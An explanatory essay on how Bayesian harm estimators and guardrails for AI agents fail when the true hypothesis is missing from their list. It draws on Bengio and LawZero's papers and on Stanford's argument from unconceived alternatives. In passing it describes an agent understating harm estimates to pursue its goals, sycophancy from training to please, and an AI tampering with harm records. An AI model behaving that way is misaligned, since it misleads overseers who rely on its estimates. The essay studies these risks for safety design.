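# Unconceived alternatives and the catch-all hypothesis in Bayesian estimates of harm

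## Bayesian harm estimates and the hypotheses they leave out

In Bayesian reasoning, the *catch-all hypothesis* is the claim that none of the hypotheses a reasoner has stated is true. A Bayesian spreads probability over a list of hypotheses and shifts it between them as evidence comes in, but the calculation doesn't ensure that the true hypothesis is on the list. Philosophers of science have discussed this problem mostly in relation to scientific theories. It matters at least as much for estimates of risk, because a danger adds nothing to the estimate if no hypothesis on the list describes it.

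In AI safety, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist best known for helping develop deep learning, has argued with several groups of co-authors that a Bayesian system should estimate the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm, and that the action should go ahead only if that probability is low enough. A *harm estimator* is a system that outputs the probability that a proposed action will cause a specified harm, and a *guardrail* is a rule that blocks the action if that probability passes a threshold. How much we can trust them depends partly on which hypotheses the estimator leaves out.

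### Prior, likelihood and posterior

An *explicit hypothesis* is one that the reasoner has stated and can use to compute how probable the data are. Bayes' rule needs two numbers for each. The *prior* is the probability the reasoner gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, favour a prior that rewards brevity: every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The *likelihood* is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data the reasoner has in fact observed. Multiplying the two, and dividing by the total of all such products, yields the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis in light of the data:

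$$P(h_i \mid D) = \frac{P(h_i)\,P(D \mid h_i)}{\sum_j P(h_j)\,P(D \mid h_j)}$$

Here $D$ is the data, and the sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis on the list. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take the list to be a fixed set of theories and assume that it includes the true one.

In an invented example, an AI agent that runs the pumps and valves of a town's water supply proposes to close one valve for an hour. The engineers want to know the probability that the closure will cause contaminated water to reach a household. They have three theories about the pipes beyond the valve, each meant as a complete account of what the closure could do. The first is that the pipes are sound. The second is that some seals have worn, so a little dirt gets in when the pressure changes. The third is that the main has a crack, and a fall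 in pressure would draw groundwater into it. The data are one night of steady pressure readings, which are most probable if the pipes are sound.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm if the valve closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pipes | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.001 |
| Worn seals | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Cracked main | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

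The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by 0.30 gives posteriors that add up to one. They would do so whatever the readings had been. If the night had been so odd that all three likelihoods were a thousand times smaller, the products and their total would shrink by the same factor, and the posteriors would still be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An engineer looking at the raw likelihoods might well suspect that something was happening that none of the theories covered. Small likelihoods prove little by themselves, because any long and detailed record is improbable under every theory, including the true one. But the formula doesn't take that suspicion into account at all, because a posterior only measures how a theory compares with the others on the list. The posteriors add up to one because the engineers have treated the list as exhaustive, which means they gave everything else a probability of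 zero before looking at any data.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that it is an open question whether the Bayesian formalism is agnostic enough about the choice of theories. They adopted the formalism anyway, for reasons that the water example also illustrates.

### What an average of 2.27% depends on

To get a single figure for the valve closure, the harm estimator weights each theory's harm probability by that theory's posterior:

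$$0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0227$$

The averaged harm is 2.27%, while an estimator that used only the best-supported theory would have output 0.1%. The cracked-main theory holds a tenth of the posterior but supplies 88% of the averaged estimate. The gap between the two estimates is much of the safety case for averaging. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary ways of training a neural network can put all the belief in one explanation of the data when another explanation fits equally well and predicts harm.

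Including or omitting one unlikely theory can therefore change the harm estimate a great deal. If the engineers had never thought of a cracked main, their two remaining theories would have had posteriors of 7/9 and 2/9, and the averaged harm would have been 0.3%. Nothing about the calculation would have looked wrong. In its simplest form, the guardrail of the 2024 paper rejects an action when the averaged harm probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it would block the valve closure if the engineers had listed all three theories, but allow it if they had left out the cracked main.

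Engineers with three theories are not obviously better able to rule out a fourth than engineers with two were to rule out a third. The 2.27% figure is therefore the probability of harm given the readings *and given that one of the three theories is true*.

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One of them has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories is like letting the members vote, and Bengio and colleagues worry that the correct member may be outvoted. They therefore propose upper bounds on harm that lean towards the more pessimistic of the plausible theories. These bounds still require the correct theory to be among those considered. The catch-all hypothesis covers the case in which it is not.

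Two more terms are useful. An *unconceived alternative* is a serious rival hypothesis that nobody, or no part of the system, has yet formulated. It differs from the catch-all hypothesis in being a particular theory, with a content that someone might one day write down, whereas the catch-all only denies the theories already written. The *reserve* is the probability that a reasoner gives to the catch-all. Writing $r$ for the reserve and $h$ for the probability of harm if none of the three theories is true, the full estimate for the valve becomes

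$$P(\text{harm}) = (1 - r) \times 0.0227 + r \times h$$

Here 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the proportions in which the engineers divide their belief among the three theories, and $r$ is the belief they withhold from all three after seeing the readings. Setting $r$ to zero gives 2.27% again. With any other value, the estimate also depends on $h$, which is hard to set because saying only that all three theories are false gives no definite probability to contaminated water or to the pressure readings.

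### A predictor with nothing to gain

The agent seeking to close the valve may well have the most detailed picture of what it is about to do, but it is a poor choice to estimate the harm. If developers have trained it by rewarding outcomes, it may have learned to pursue them, and a low estimate of the harm would then help it do so. Assistants raise a related worry. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people trains it to "care" about the consequences of its own outputs, and that flattery is one result.

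Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build an alternative. In *Introducing LawZero*, he states the question the guardrail has to answer: "is this proposed action from the AI agent likely to cause harm?" He wants the answer to come from a system without goals. The 2025 paper traces dangerous agency to the combination of intelligence, affordances (the means of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. Its proposed system, the Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to outputting probabilities, and is supposed to have no goals.

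Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work out what this would require of training. The predictor learns from a fixed body of data, and training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. They argue that, under stated assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Their guardrail withholds an output if releasing it, rather than holding it back, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, where the odds are $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$. If the water had a 0.5% chance of contamination with the valve left open, closing it would multiply the odds by about 4.6. A missing theory can make this comparison wrong as easily as it can a plain threshold.

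All of this defends against a predictor that skews its estimates to serve a goal, but it does not fix a missing hypothesis. A predictor with no goals would still output 0.3% for the valve if the cracked main were not among its theories. Under the paper's definition, a predictor is honest if it reports the Bayesian posterior faithfully, even if that posterior is mistaken. Bengio and colleagues set aside the question of whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards, which they treat as separate from their theorems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise excludes "one-off honest mistakes" from the safety case.

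### Unlisted mechanisms and unlisted harms

Two quite different things can be missing from a harm estimate, and the water example has room for both.

Suppose that a plant nursery beyond the valve has left a hose hanging in a tank of pesticide. When the pressure drops, the hose siphons pesticide back into the main, and contaminated water reaches a household. The engineers had asked about this harm, but none of their theories included this cause, which makes it an *unlisted mechanism*. They could not have detected the hose from their readings, because it had no effect on them during a night of steady pressure. The evidence therefore supported sound pipes plus a hose just as strongly as sound pipes alone.

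In theory, LawZero's design accounts for mechanisms that would otherwise go unlisted. Bengio and colleagues let the list include causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, give every one a prior above zero, and require that at least one be correct. The hose is therefore already on the list, somewhere far down. But a working system cannot go through the whole list. Bengio and colleagues say that exact averaging is intractable, and they propose a component called the Explainer, which suggests a small set of relevant statements for the predictor to evaluate and average over. If the Explainer never suggests anything like a hose in a tank, the explicit part of the calculation omits it, and at best the neural network's direct guess makes some allowance for it. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists a related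 open problem, which is that a full explanatory theory will usually be too large to calculate with, so the estimator may have to use partial ones. The definition of an unconceived alternative refers to parts of a system because a hypothesis can belong to the mathematical ideal even if no component of the actual machine has ever formulated it.

Suppose instead that the pipes are sound and there is no hose, but closing the valve leaves the hydrants on one street dry, and a house burns down. The engineers may have fully understood the loss of pressure, and their estimator may have output the right probability of contaminated water, but their definition of harm did not include fire. The fire is an *unlisted harm*. Reserving probability for missing theories of the pipes would not have caught it, because no theory of the pipes was missing.

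In the 2026 paper, the designers fix the harmful event in advance. The authors leave open whether the designers have identified the right event, which they call a very difficult normative question. They allow the designers to describe the event in ordinary language, with the posterior spread over several readings of the words, which helps somewhat. Had the engineers written "serious injury or loss to residents" instead of "contaminated water reaches a household", the fire would have counted, but the estimator would have needed a theory that connects a valve to a fire. Widening the wording can therefore turn an unlisted harm into an unlisted mechanism. It also adds uncertainty about what the words cover. A reserve for unlisted mechanisms covers unlisted harms only to the extent that the description of harm is broad enough to include them.

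Suppose the engineers have settled on a description of harm and want to reserve some probability for mechanisms they have not thought of. If they reserve 5% and can say nothing about $h$, the probability of harm from closing the valve lies anywhere between 2.16% and 7.16%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the closure at the low end of that range and block it at the high end. The 5% reserve is also arbitrary. Can anyone justify a particular reserve for possibilities that nobody has described? If so, how should it affect the decision to act or refuse?

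## A harm bound that needs the true theory on the list

The engineers' 2.27% is an average over theories, so the true probability of contamination could be much higher. The final version of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Bengio and colleagues published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, gives upper bounds on the true probability of harm. A system with enough computing power could calculate these bounds from its own posteriors. Every proof assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true theory is in the set considered and has a prior above zero.

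### Independent observations

The simplest bound applies when observations are independent and come from one unchanging source. The set of theories may be infinite if it is countable, but no two theories may assign identical probabilities to the data. Under Proposition 3.1, it then holds with probability one that the true theory's posterior tends to one as data accumulate and that, from some point on, no rival has a higher posterior.

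To see why, compare the truth $\tau^*$ with a single rival $\tau$. Each observation $z$ multiplies the ratio of their posteriors by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to $z$. On average, the logarithm of the posterior ratio grows with every observation by

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\log\frac{P_{\tau^*}(z)}{P_{\tau}(z)}$$

Statisticians call this quantity the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two theories give the same probabilities and positive otherwise, so evidence for the true theory builds up at a steady average rate.

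Proposition 3.3 turns this into a harm bound. For a proposed action, the system multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm probability under that theory and picks the theory with the largest product. For the valve, the products are 0.0007 for sound pipes, 0.002 for worn seals and 0.02 for the cracked main, so the guardrail would use the cracked main's harm probability of 20% instead of 2.27%. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the chosen theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one, because the chosen theory's posterior is no higher than the true theory's and its product is at least as large.

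Before that point the bound can fail badly. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.001 and a harm probability of 90%, while a false one has a posterior of 0.999 and a harm probability of 1%. The false theory has the larger product of posterior and harm probability, so the bound is 1%. Bengio and colleagues prove that a finite amount of data is enough, but Proposition 3.3 doesn't give the amount, so the engineers couldn't use it to tell whether one night of readings is enough.

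### Observations that depend on earlier actions

An AI agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. The true theory may then never become the most probable one. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. If that observation favours the false theory, later observations cannot correct the mistake, because both theories assign them the same probabilities.

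Proposition 4.2 still gives a lower bound on the true theory's posterior. For any chosen $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that posterior never falls below $\delta$ times the theory's prior. Suppose the main really is cracked, and the engineers gave that theory a prior of 0.2. With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never drops below 0.01, however many readings they take.

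The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. This reciprocal does not rise in expectation from one observation to the next, and Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, a buyer could expect a profit by waiting to sell at that level. The posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its starting value.

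Here $i^*$ is the true theory and $P(i^*)$ is its prior. The bound in Proposition 4.3 is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, as before, divided by $\delta P(i^*)$ in case the true theory's posterior has fallen to its floor. For the valve this gives $0.02/(0.05 \times 0.2) = 2$, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the weak bound can be far above one.

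Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 do better by discarding implausible theories first. The system ranks the theories by posterior, highest first, and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of all theories down to and including it. This is the paper's equation 7, with $i^n$ for the theory in $n$th place and $D$ for the data:

$$\mathcal{I}^{\alpha} = \Big\{\, i^n : P(i^n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i^m \mid D) \Big\}$$

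For the three theories of the pipes, the fractions are 0.7/0.7 = 1, 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 and 0.1/1 = 0.1. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability in the set as its bound. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the set contains only sound pipes and worn seals, and the bound is 1%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05 adds the cracked main and raises the bound to 20%.

By Proposition 4.4, if $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory belongs to this set at every moment. This follows from the floor, which keeps the true theory's posterior above $\alpha$. Since the combined posterior never exceeds one, the true theory always passes the test. Proposition 4.5 adds only that when the set contains the true theory, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

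The guarantee applies to every future time and every context at once, including contexts where nobody has any data. The true theory gives the right harm probability there too, and the most pessimistic theory in the set gives one at least as high. The whole guarantee depends on the true theory being in the set.

### How small α has to be

The designers must choose $\alpha$ without knowing which theory is true. With 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Before any data arrive, the set contains all 1,024 theories, and the bound is the highest estimate of harm that any of them gives. A theory drops out only when its posterior falls to roughly a twentieth of its prior.

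The designers' choice is harder with unequal priors, because they have to guess a lower limit for the prior of a theory they can't identify. If they guess too high, the guarantee no longer holds, and nothing in the calculation shows this. If $P(i^*) = 0$, no $\alpha$ works, because it would have to be below zero, and the floor in Proposition 4.2 is also zero. The designers could add the catch-all to the set of plausible theories, but the guardrail would then need a harm probability for it.

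### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails built on these bounds in a small simulation of a *bandit*, which is a choice among several options, or arms, that each give a random reward. Each of the ten arms had a visible list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward was the number of positions at which both its list and a single hidden list of the same length had a one. If any reward passed a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so an agent that sought high rewards also risked an explosion. Bengio and colleagues meant this to mimic cases in which profit conflicts with safety.

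There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, so there are 1,024 theories. The agent began with equal priors and updated them after each reward. It favoured arms with high expected rewards but chose with some randomness. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if a guardrail rejected all ten arms. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

Each of the four guardrails rejected an arm when its estimate of the explosion probability passed a threshold $C$. One used the bound of Proposition 3.3, another the bound of Proposition 4.5, and a third the ordinary posterior average. The fourth used the true theory, which no real system could do.

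| Guardrail | What happened |
|---|---|
| True theory ("cheating") | Almost no deaths at small $C$, but many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Posterior average | No deaths at small $C$; frequent deaths at larger $C$, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Proposition 4.5, $\alpha$ near 1 | Few rejections and frequent deaths; more reward up to a point, until early deaths began to cut it at $C = 0.1$ |
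| Proposition 4.5, middling $\alpha$ | Close to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Proposition 4.5, $\alpha$ near 0 | Almost every action rejected, with few deaths and little reward, even at larger $C$ |
| Proposition 3.3 | About as conservative as Proposition 4.5 with a low $\alpha$ |

Agents died under the cheating guardrail because a per-action threshold of 0.1 is loose even for a system with a perfect theory. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% risk of dying at some point in the episode. The caution of the Proposition 3.3 guardrail is harder to attribute to the theorem, because the data here were not independent and some theories may have been duplicates.

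In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the Proposition 4.5 estimate was at or above the true risk when an agent picked arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least $1 - \alpha/P(i^*)$. With 1,024 equal priors, this guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001, and for larger $\alpha$ the observed frequency was well above the guaranteed one. However, the high overall frequency came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low.

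The simulation drew every hidden list at random from the same 1,024 lists to which the agent gave equal priors, so realizability held in every episode. The experiment therefore measures what the agent gives up by being cautious when the truth is among its candidates, but it doesn't test any of the guardrails when the truth is missing.

### Where the posterior goes when the truth is missing

Bengio and colleagues remark that if the true theory is not in the set in Proposition 3.1, the posterior gathers on the theories closest to the truth, meaning those with the smallest relative entropy to it. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to study this behaviour, in 1966. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the standard conditions for a finite list: every theory has a positive prior and a finite relative entropy, and one of them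 is strictly the closest. For infinite sets, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) used examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* to show that the usual condition on the prior is not enough for convergence to the closest theory.

No amount of data gives probability to theories that were not considered, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) makes the same point for infinite sets of theories.

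The posterior need not settle down, either. Bengio and colleagues consider a fair coin and two theories, that heads has probability $p$ and that it has probability $1-p$, with a prior of zero on the truth. Both theories are equally far from the truth, and the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. If the two values are 60% and 40%, a surplus of 20 heads over tails after 1,000 tosses gives odds of more than 3,300 to one in favour of the 60% theory, and a surplus of at least 20 in one direction or the other is more likely than not. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses a similar example, in which a naive Bayesian becomes strongly convinced that one of two equally bad theories is better. It also cites a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford about classification with an infinite set of models, in which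 most of the posterior stays on bad models forever, although which bad model it favours keeps changing.

A statistician would at least see from the coin's record that neither theory fits it well. The more worrying case for a guardrail is when the closest theory fits perfectly.

### Winter records and a summer hazard

The hose in the pesticide tank is such a case if the nursery fills the tank only in summer. Suppose that closing the valve never contaminates the water in winter but does so 90% of the time in summer, and that all the records come from winter. The engineers have two theories, each with a prior of 0.5. The first is that the pipes are sound and closing the valve is always harmless. The second is that the seals are so bad that closing the valve has a 10% chance of contaminating the water in any season.

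In winter the sound-pipes theory gives exactly the same probabilities as the truth, so over the recorded contexts its relative entropy is zero. Each clean closure multiplies the odds in its favour by 1/0.9. The estimates for a summer closure then develop like this:

| Clean winter closures | Posterior of worn seals | Averaged harm, summer closure | Pessimistic bound, $\alpha = 0.0004$ | True harm, summer closure |
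|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 2.6% | 10% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05% | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0003% | 0% | 90% |

A guardrail that uses the average and a 1% threshold would block a summer closure at first but allow it after 21 clean winter closures, so the engineers would have been safer with less data. A smaller $\alpha$ doesn't fix the pessimistic bound, because 10% is the worst prediction on the list. Checking how well the theory fits the records wouldn't help either, because it fits all of them.

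The engineers now add the hose theory with a prior of 1% and split the rest equally between the other two theories. Winter closures can't distinguish the hose from sound pipes, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same while the probability of worn seals shrinks. After 100 clean closures, the hose theory has a posterior of about 2%. The averaged harm for a summer closure is 1.8%, which is enough to block it, and with $\alpha = 0.0004$ the pessimistic bound is 90%. Proposition 4.5 works here without any summer records because the engineers put the right theory on the list and gave it a modest prior.

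Bengio and colleagues give their own example of this structure. In one theory the harm variable means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that the records show harm. As long as the recording system works, the data favour neither theory, but a small enough $\alpha$ will very probably keep both in the plausible set. An AI system could then try to avoid tampering with the records even if it has never seen anyone do so. Again, this depends on the theory about real harm being on the list.

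More varied data would help the engineers, but the guardrail affects which data they get. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose own actions produce the data. The posterior then concentrates on theories that are close to the truth, with errors about each action weighted by how often the learner has taken it. If nobody closes the valve in summer, errors about summer closures get no weight. Somebody would have to take that harmful action to produce a summer record. Bengio and colleagues sensibly want guarantees that don't rely on dangerous exploration, but without it the engineers may never get that record.

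### Does a universal language put the truth on the list?

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a safety case from July 2026, Bengio and colleagues give a reason to believe that realizability holds. Their Requirement 3.11 is that at least one causal model is correct, in the strict sense that conditioning the prior on that model yields the true probability distribution. In Remark 3.12, they support this requirement by appealing to the generality of language and computer code. They cite the Church–Turing thesis, on which a computer program can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can, and conclude that the language can express "every known scientific model". Every causal model also has a prior above zero, so both parts of realizability seem to hold.

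A guardrail may need only a good approximation of the true theory, and a hose in a tank can be described in words. For practical purposes, then, it seems fairly weak to object that the unknown models are the ones at issue and that a thesis about calculation doesn't imply that the world itself follows a computable rule. It is more useful to grant that the true theory can be written down and ask how much that helps.

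A prior above zero can still be negligible if every extra bit of description halves it. Suppose the hose, the tank and the nursery's calendar take 60 more bits to describe than sound pipes alone. The hose theory then starts with about a billionth of a billionth of the prior of sound pipes, and no number of winter closures changes that ratio. Its contribution to the averaged harm is far below any threshold a designer would choose, so the guardrail still allows the summer closure even though requirement 3.11 holds.

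Taking $\delta = 0.05$ again, the pessimistic bound would catch the hose only with an $\alpha$ below about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. An $\alpha$ that small also admits every other theory with a comparably small posterior, including theories on which some harmless action is a catastrophe. In the earlier paper, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that simple theories that treat harmless actions as harmful may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Even with only 1,024 theories in their simulation, a low $\alpha$ led the guardrail to reject almost everything.

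A defender of the 2026 design could reply that 60 bits is too many, because a theory that already describes siphons, garden hoses and careless gardeners needs few extra bits to describe one more hose. The design also requires every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, so records of contaminated water in other towns would be evidence about this valve. This is a good reply for hazards made of familiar parts, as most hazards probably are. But it doesn't help with a mechanism that has no past instance, because the requirement rules out such mechanisms by assumption.

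The other difficulty is that the Explainer may never propose the theory, even if the theory has a decent prior. The paper's accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computation. For a real system with limited resources, Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative margins, and abstention when uncertainty is large. These precautions address uncertainty the system can measure, which a missing theory need not increase. After 100 winter closures, for example, the engineers' posterior for sound pipes was above 99.99%.

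The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses a different failure, in which training produces a dangerous predictor. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, of any group of predictors with about the same training loss. The second is the factor by which training might raise that share. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 safety-critical turns each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

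This argument defines an error as a departure from the Bayesian posterior, and a dangerous predictor as one whose deployment raises the risk of harm too far according to that posterior. Suppose the posterior gives the hose next to no weight. A predictor that copies the posterior faithfully makes no errors in this sense and counts as safe, yet it understates the harm of every summer closure. Such understatements would be extremely unlikely to coincide as independent accidents, but they happen together when they all come from one missing theory. The paper also requires that a perfect copy of the posterior, behind its guardrail, stay within the overall risk limit, but it measures this risk by the posterior too. Bengio and colleagues leave this gap open when they set aside whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

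They also accept that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some queries, and argue that such queries become rarer with more training. But an unfamiliar hazard is quite likely to turn up in a rare query. They compare the predictor to well-established scientific theories, which new experiments can overturn under conditions that nobody had tested before.

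## The argument from unconceived alternatives

Even in well-established sciences, scientists have often trusted a theory because they had ruled out every rival they could think of, and later scientists then thought of a better one. P. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, built an argument on this pattern in his 2001 paper *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* and developed it in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He was arguing against scientific realism, roughly the view that the best current theories are approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things. But his main premise is about how well people list hypotheses, so it is also relevant to people who estimate harm.

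### Ruling out every rival but one

*Elimination*, or eliminative inference, starts from a list of competing theories. Evidence refutes all but one of them, or makes the others very improbable, and the reasoner concludes that the remaining theory is probably true. The engineers would be using elimination if they inspected the seals and the main, found nothing wrong with either, and concluded that the pipes were sound. Stanford's argument, largely as Ruhmkorff (2011) reconstructs it in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, goes roughly like this:

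1. Scientists often support their fundamental theories by elimination.
2. Elimination is reliable only if they can be reasonably sure that they have considered all the plausible rivals.
3. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of rivals that the evidence of their time supported about as well, and that later scientists took seriously.
4. Present scientists are probably no better at this than their predecessors were.
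5. So there are probably unconceived alternatives to present theories too, at least where rivals are hard to exhaust, and surviving elimination isn't a good enough reason to believe a theory in those areas.

Premise 4 separates this argument from an older one, the pessimistic induction, which infers that present theories are probably false because many successful past theories turned out to be false. A realist can answer the older argument by pointing out that present theories are far more accurate than the discarded ones. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replies that his own argument generalizes from scientists rather than theories. It is much harder to claim that today's scientists are more imaginative than the best of their predecessors.

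The conclusion is also narrower than general scepticism. Stanford's doubts concern parts of nature that are hard to investigate, for example because they are very small or in the distant past. He accepts that elimination often works, and he isn't worried about evil demons or other far-fetched possibilities. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, lists the claim that self-replicating molecules emerged from a chemical soup among the conclusions at risk.

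Others had seen the problem before Stanford. Pierre Duhem, whom Konstantinou quotes, asked whether two hypotheses in physics ever form a strict dilemma, so that refuting one would prove the other. Lawrence Sklar's *Do Unborn Hypotheses Have Rights?* (1981) assumed that there are vast numbers of respectable hypotheses nobody has yet thought of, and Stanford criticized him for not arguing for this. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available theory may be only "the best of a bad lot". *The Pursuit of Knowledge and the Problem of the Unconceived Alternatives*, by Sterpetti and Bertolaso, quotes a passage in which he adds that anyone who thinks the best theory on a list is probably true must already believe that the truth is probably on the list. This is close to the realizability assumption behind the harm bounds, except that van Fraassen requires only that the truth is probably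 on the list. Stanford's contribution was to look for historical evidence of how often the list is incomplete.

### What a reserve does to the surviving theory

Suppose elimination has left one theory with 90% of the probability among the explicit hypotheses. If the reasoner reserves 30% for the catch-all, that theory's probability is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and the other explicit theories share the remaining 7%.

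More elimination doesn't help much. Suppose new evidence refutes those other theories completely but doesn't favour either the survivor or the catch-all. The survivor then rises to 0.63/0.93, or about 68%, and the reserve rises as well, from 30% to about 32%. Ruhmkorff's later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, gives the general formula for the most that a surviving theory can reach in this way:

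$$\frac{P(H_b)}{P(H_b) + P(H_c)}$$

Here $H_b$ is the best explicit theory and $H_c$ is the catch-all. If Stanford is right that the best theory probably has at least one equally plausible unconceived rival, the catch-all should be about as probable as the best theory. The fraction then can't go above about one half, however many explicit rivals the evidence refutes.

A scientist who gives a theory a probability of 63%, or even 50%, can still use it without fully believing it. A guardrail can tolerate less uncertainty. If the engineers reserved 30% of their probability for unlisted possibilities and knew nothing about how harmful those were, the probability of contamination from closing the valve could be anywhere from 1.6% to 31.6%. So it matters a lot whether Stanford's history supports a reserve that large, and whether it supports any reserve for valves.

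### Darwin, Galton and Weismann

Stanford took his main cases from nineteenth-century biology. He thought missed alternatives would be harder to find there than in theoretical physics, and he chose a period recent enough that its biologists shared basic assumptions with today's.

In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed a theory of inheritance called pangenesis, in which every cell of the body throws off tiny particles, or gemmules. These circulate, multiply and collect in the reproductive cells, and later direct growth in the offspring. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, describe how much the theory could explain. On this theory, children resemble their parents because they receive gemmules from them. Ancestral traits can reappear because some gemmules lie dormant for generations, and an animal can regrow a lost limb because gemmules gather where the limb was.

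According to pangenesis, the parts of a parent's body cause the corresponding parts of the child's. Darwin missed the possibility that the two resemble each other because of a common cause, the hereditary material that parent and child share in modern genetics. Stanford's *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* treats this as the crucial alternative. Darwin didn't recognize it as a serious contender even when Francis Galton presented a theory of this kind. Darwin publicly called pangenesis provisional, but he wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that if it was stillborn now, it would surely reappear one day under another name.

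Galton, too, overlooked some possibilities. Ruhmkorff reports that Galton thought each unit of hereditary information took effect automatically, and so didn't consider that its effect might depend on its relations to other units. Nor did he consider that hereditary material could encode an organ without itself developing into one.

August Weismann held that parents pass on only the hereditary material in their sperm and egg cells, as Arizona State University's *August Friedrich Leopold Weismann (1834-1914)* explains. To account for how a single fertilized egg produces such different kinds of cell, he proposed that the hereditary material breaks up as the embryo develops, so that different cells get different pieces. It didn't occur to him that specialized cells could each keep a complete copy.

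The three men failed to think of ideas that later biologists adopted, but it is less clear that the evidence of the time supported those ideas equally well, as premise 3 requires. Votsis objects that Stanford's requirements for a genuine rival are too weak, because a theory could meet them when no evidence was available. That may be a fair complaint about a theory of heredity, but it matters less for a guardrail, because a rival that no evidence has yet tested can still be dangerous. The hose in the pesticide tank was such a rival during the winter.

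Novick and Scholl object instead that Darwin's profession didn't share his confidence. The critic George Henry Lewes admired the explanatory power of pangenesis but pointed out that every element of it was an inference. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed its unknowns, starting with whether gemmules existed. In 1911, Arend Hagedoorn criticized Weismann for inventing living particles just to explain the facts. According to Novick and Scholl, biologists followed the *vera causa* (true cause) ideal, which requires evidence that a cause exists and can produce the effect, independent of how well it would explain things. Novick and Scholl agree with Stanford that inferring a theory from its explanatory success is unreliable, but they think biologists have relied on such inferences much less than he supposes.

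This weakens the historical case considerably, but the standard would be a poor fit for a guardrail. Lewes could treat pangenesis as unproven and wait for better evidence, while the guardrail has to allow or block the valve closure now. If it counted only causes independently shown to exist, it would give the hose no weight until someone found it.

### Missing a rival when there is one

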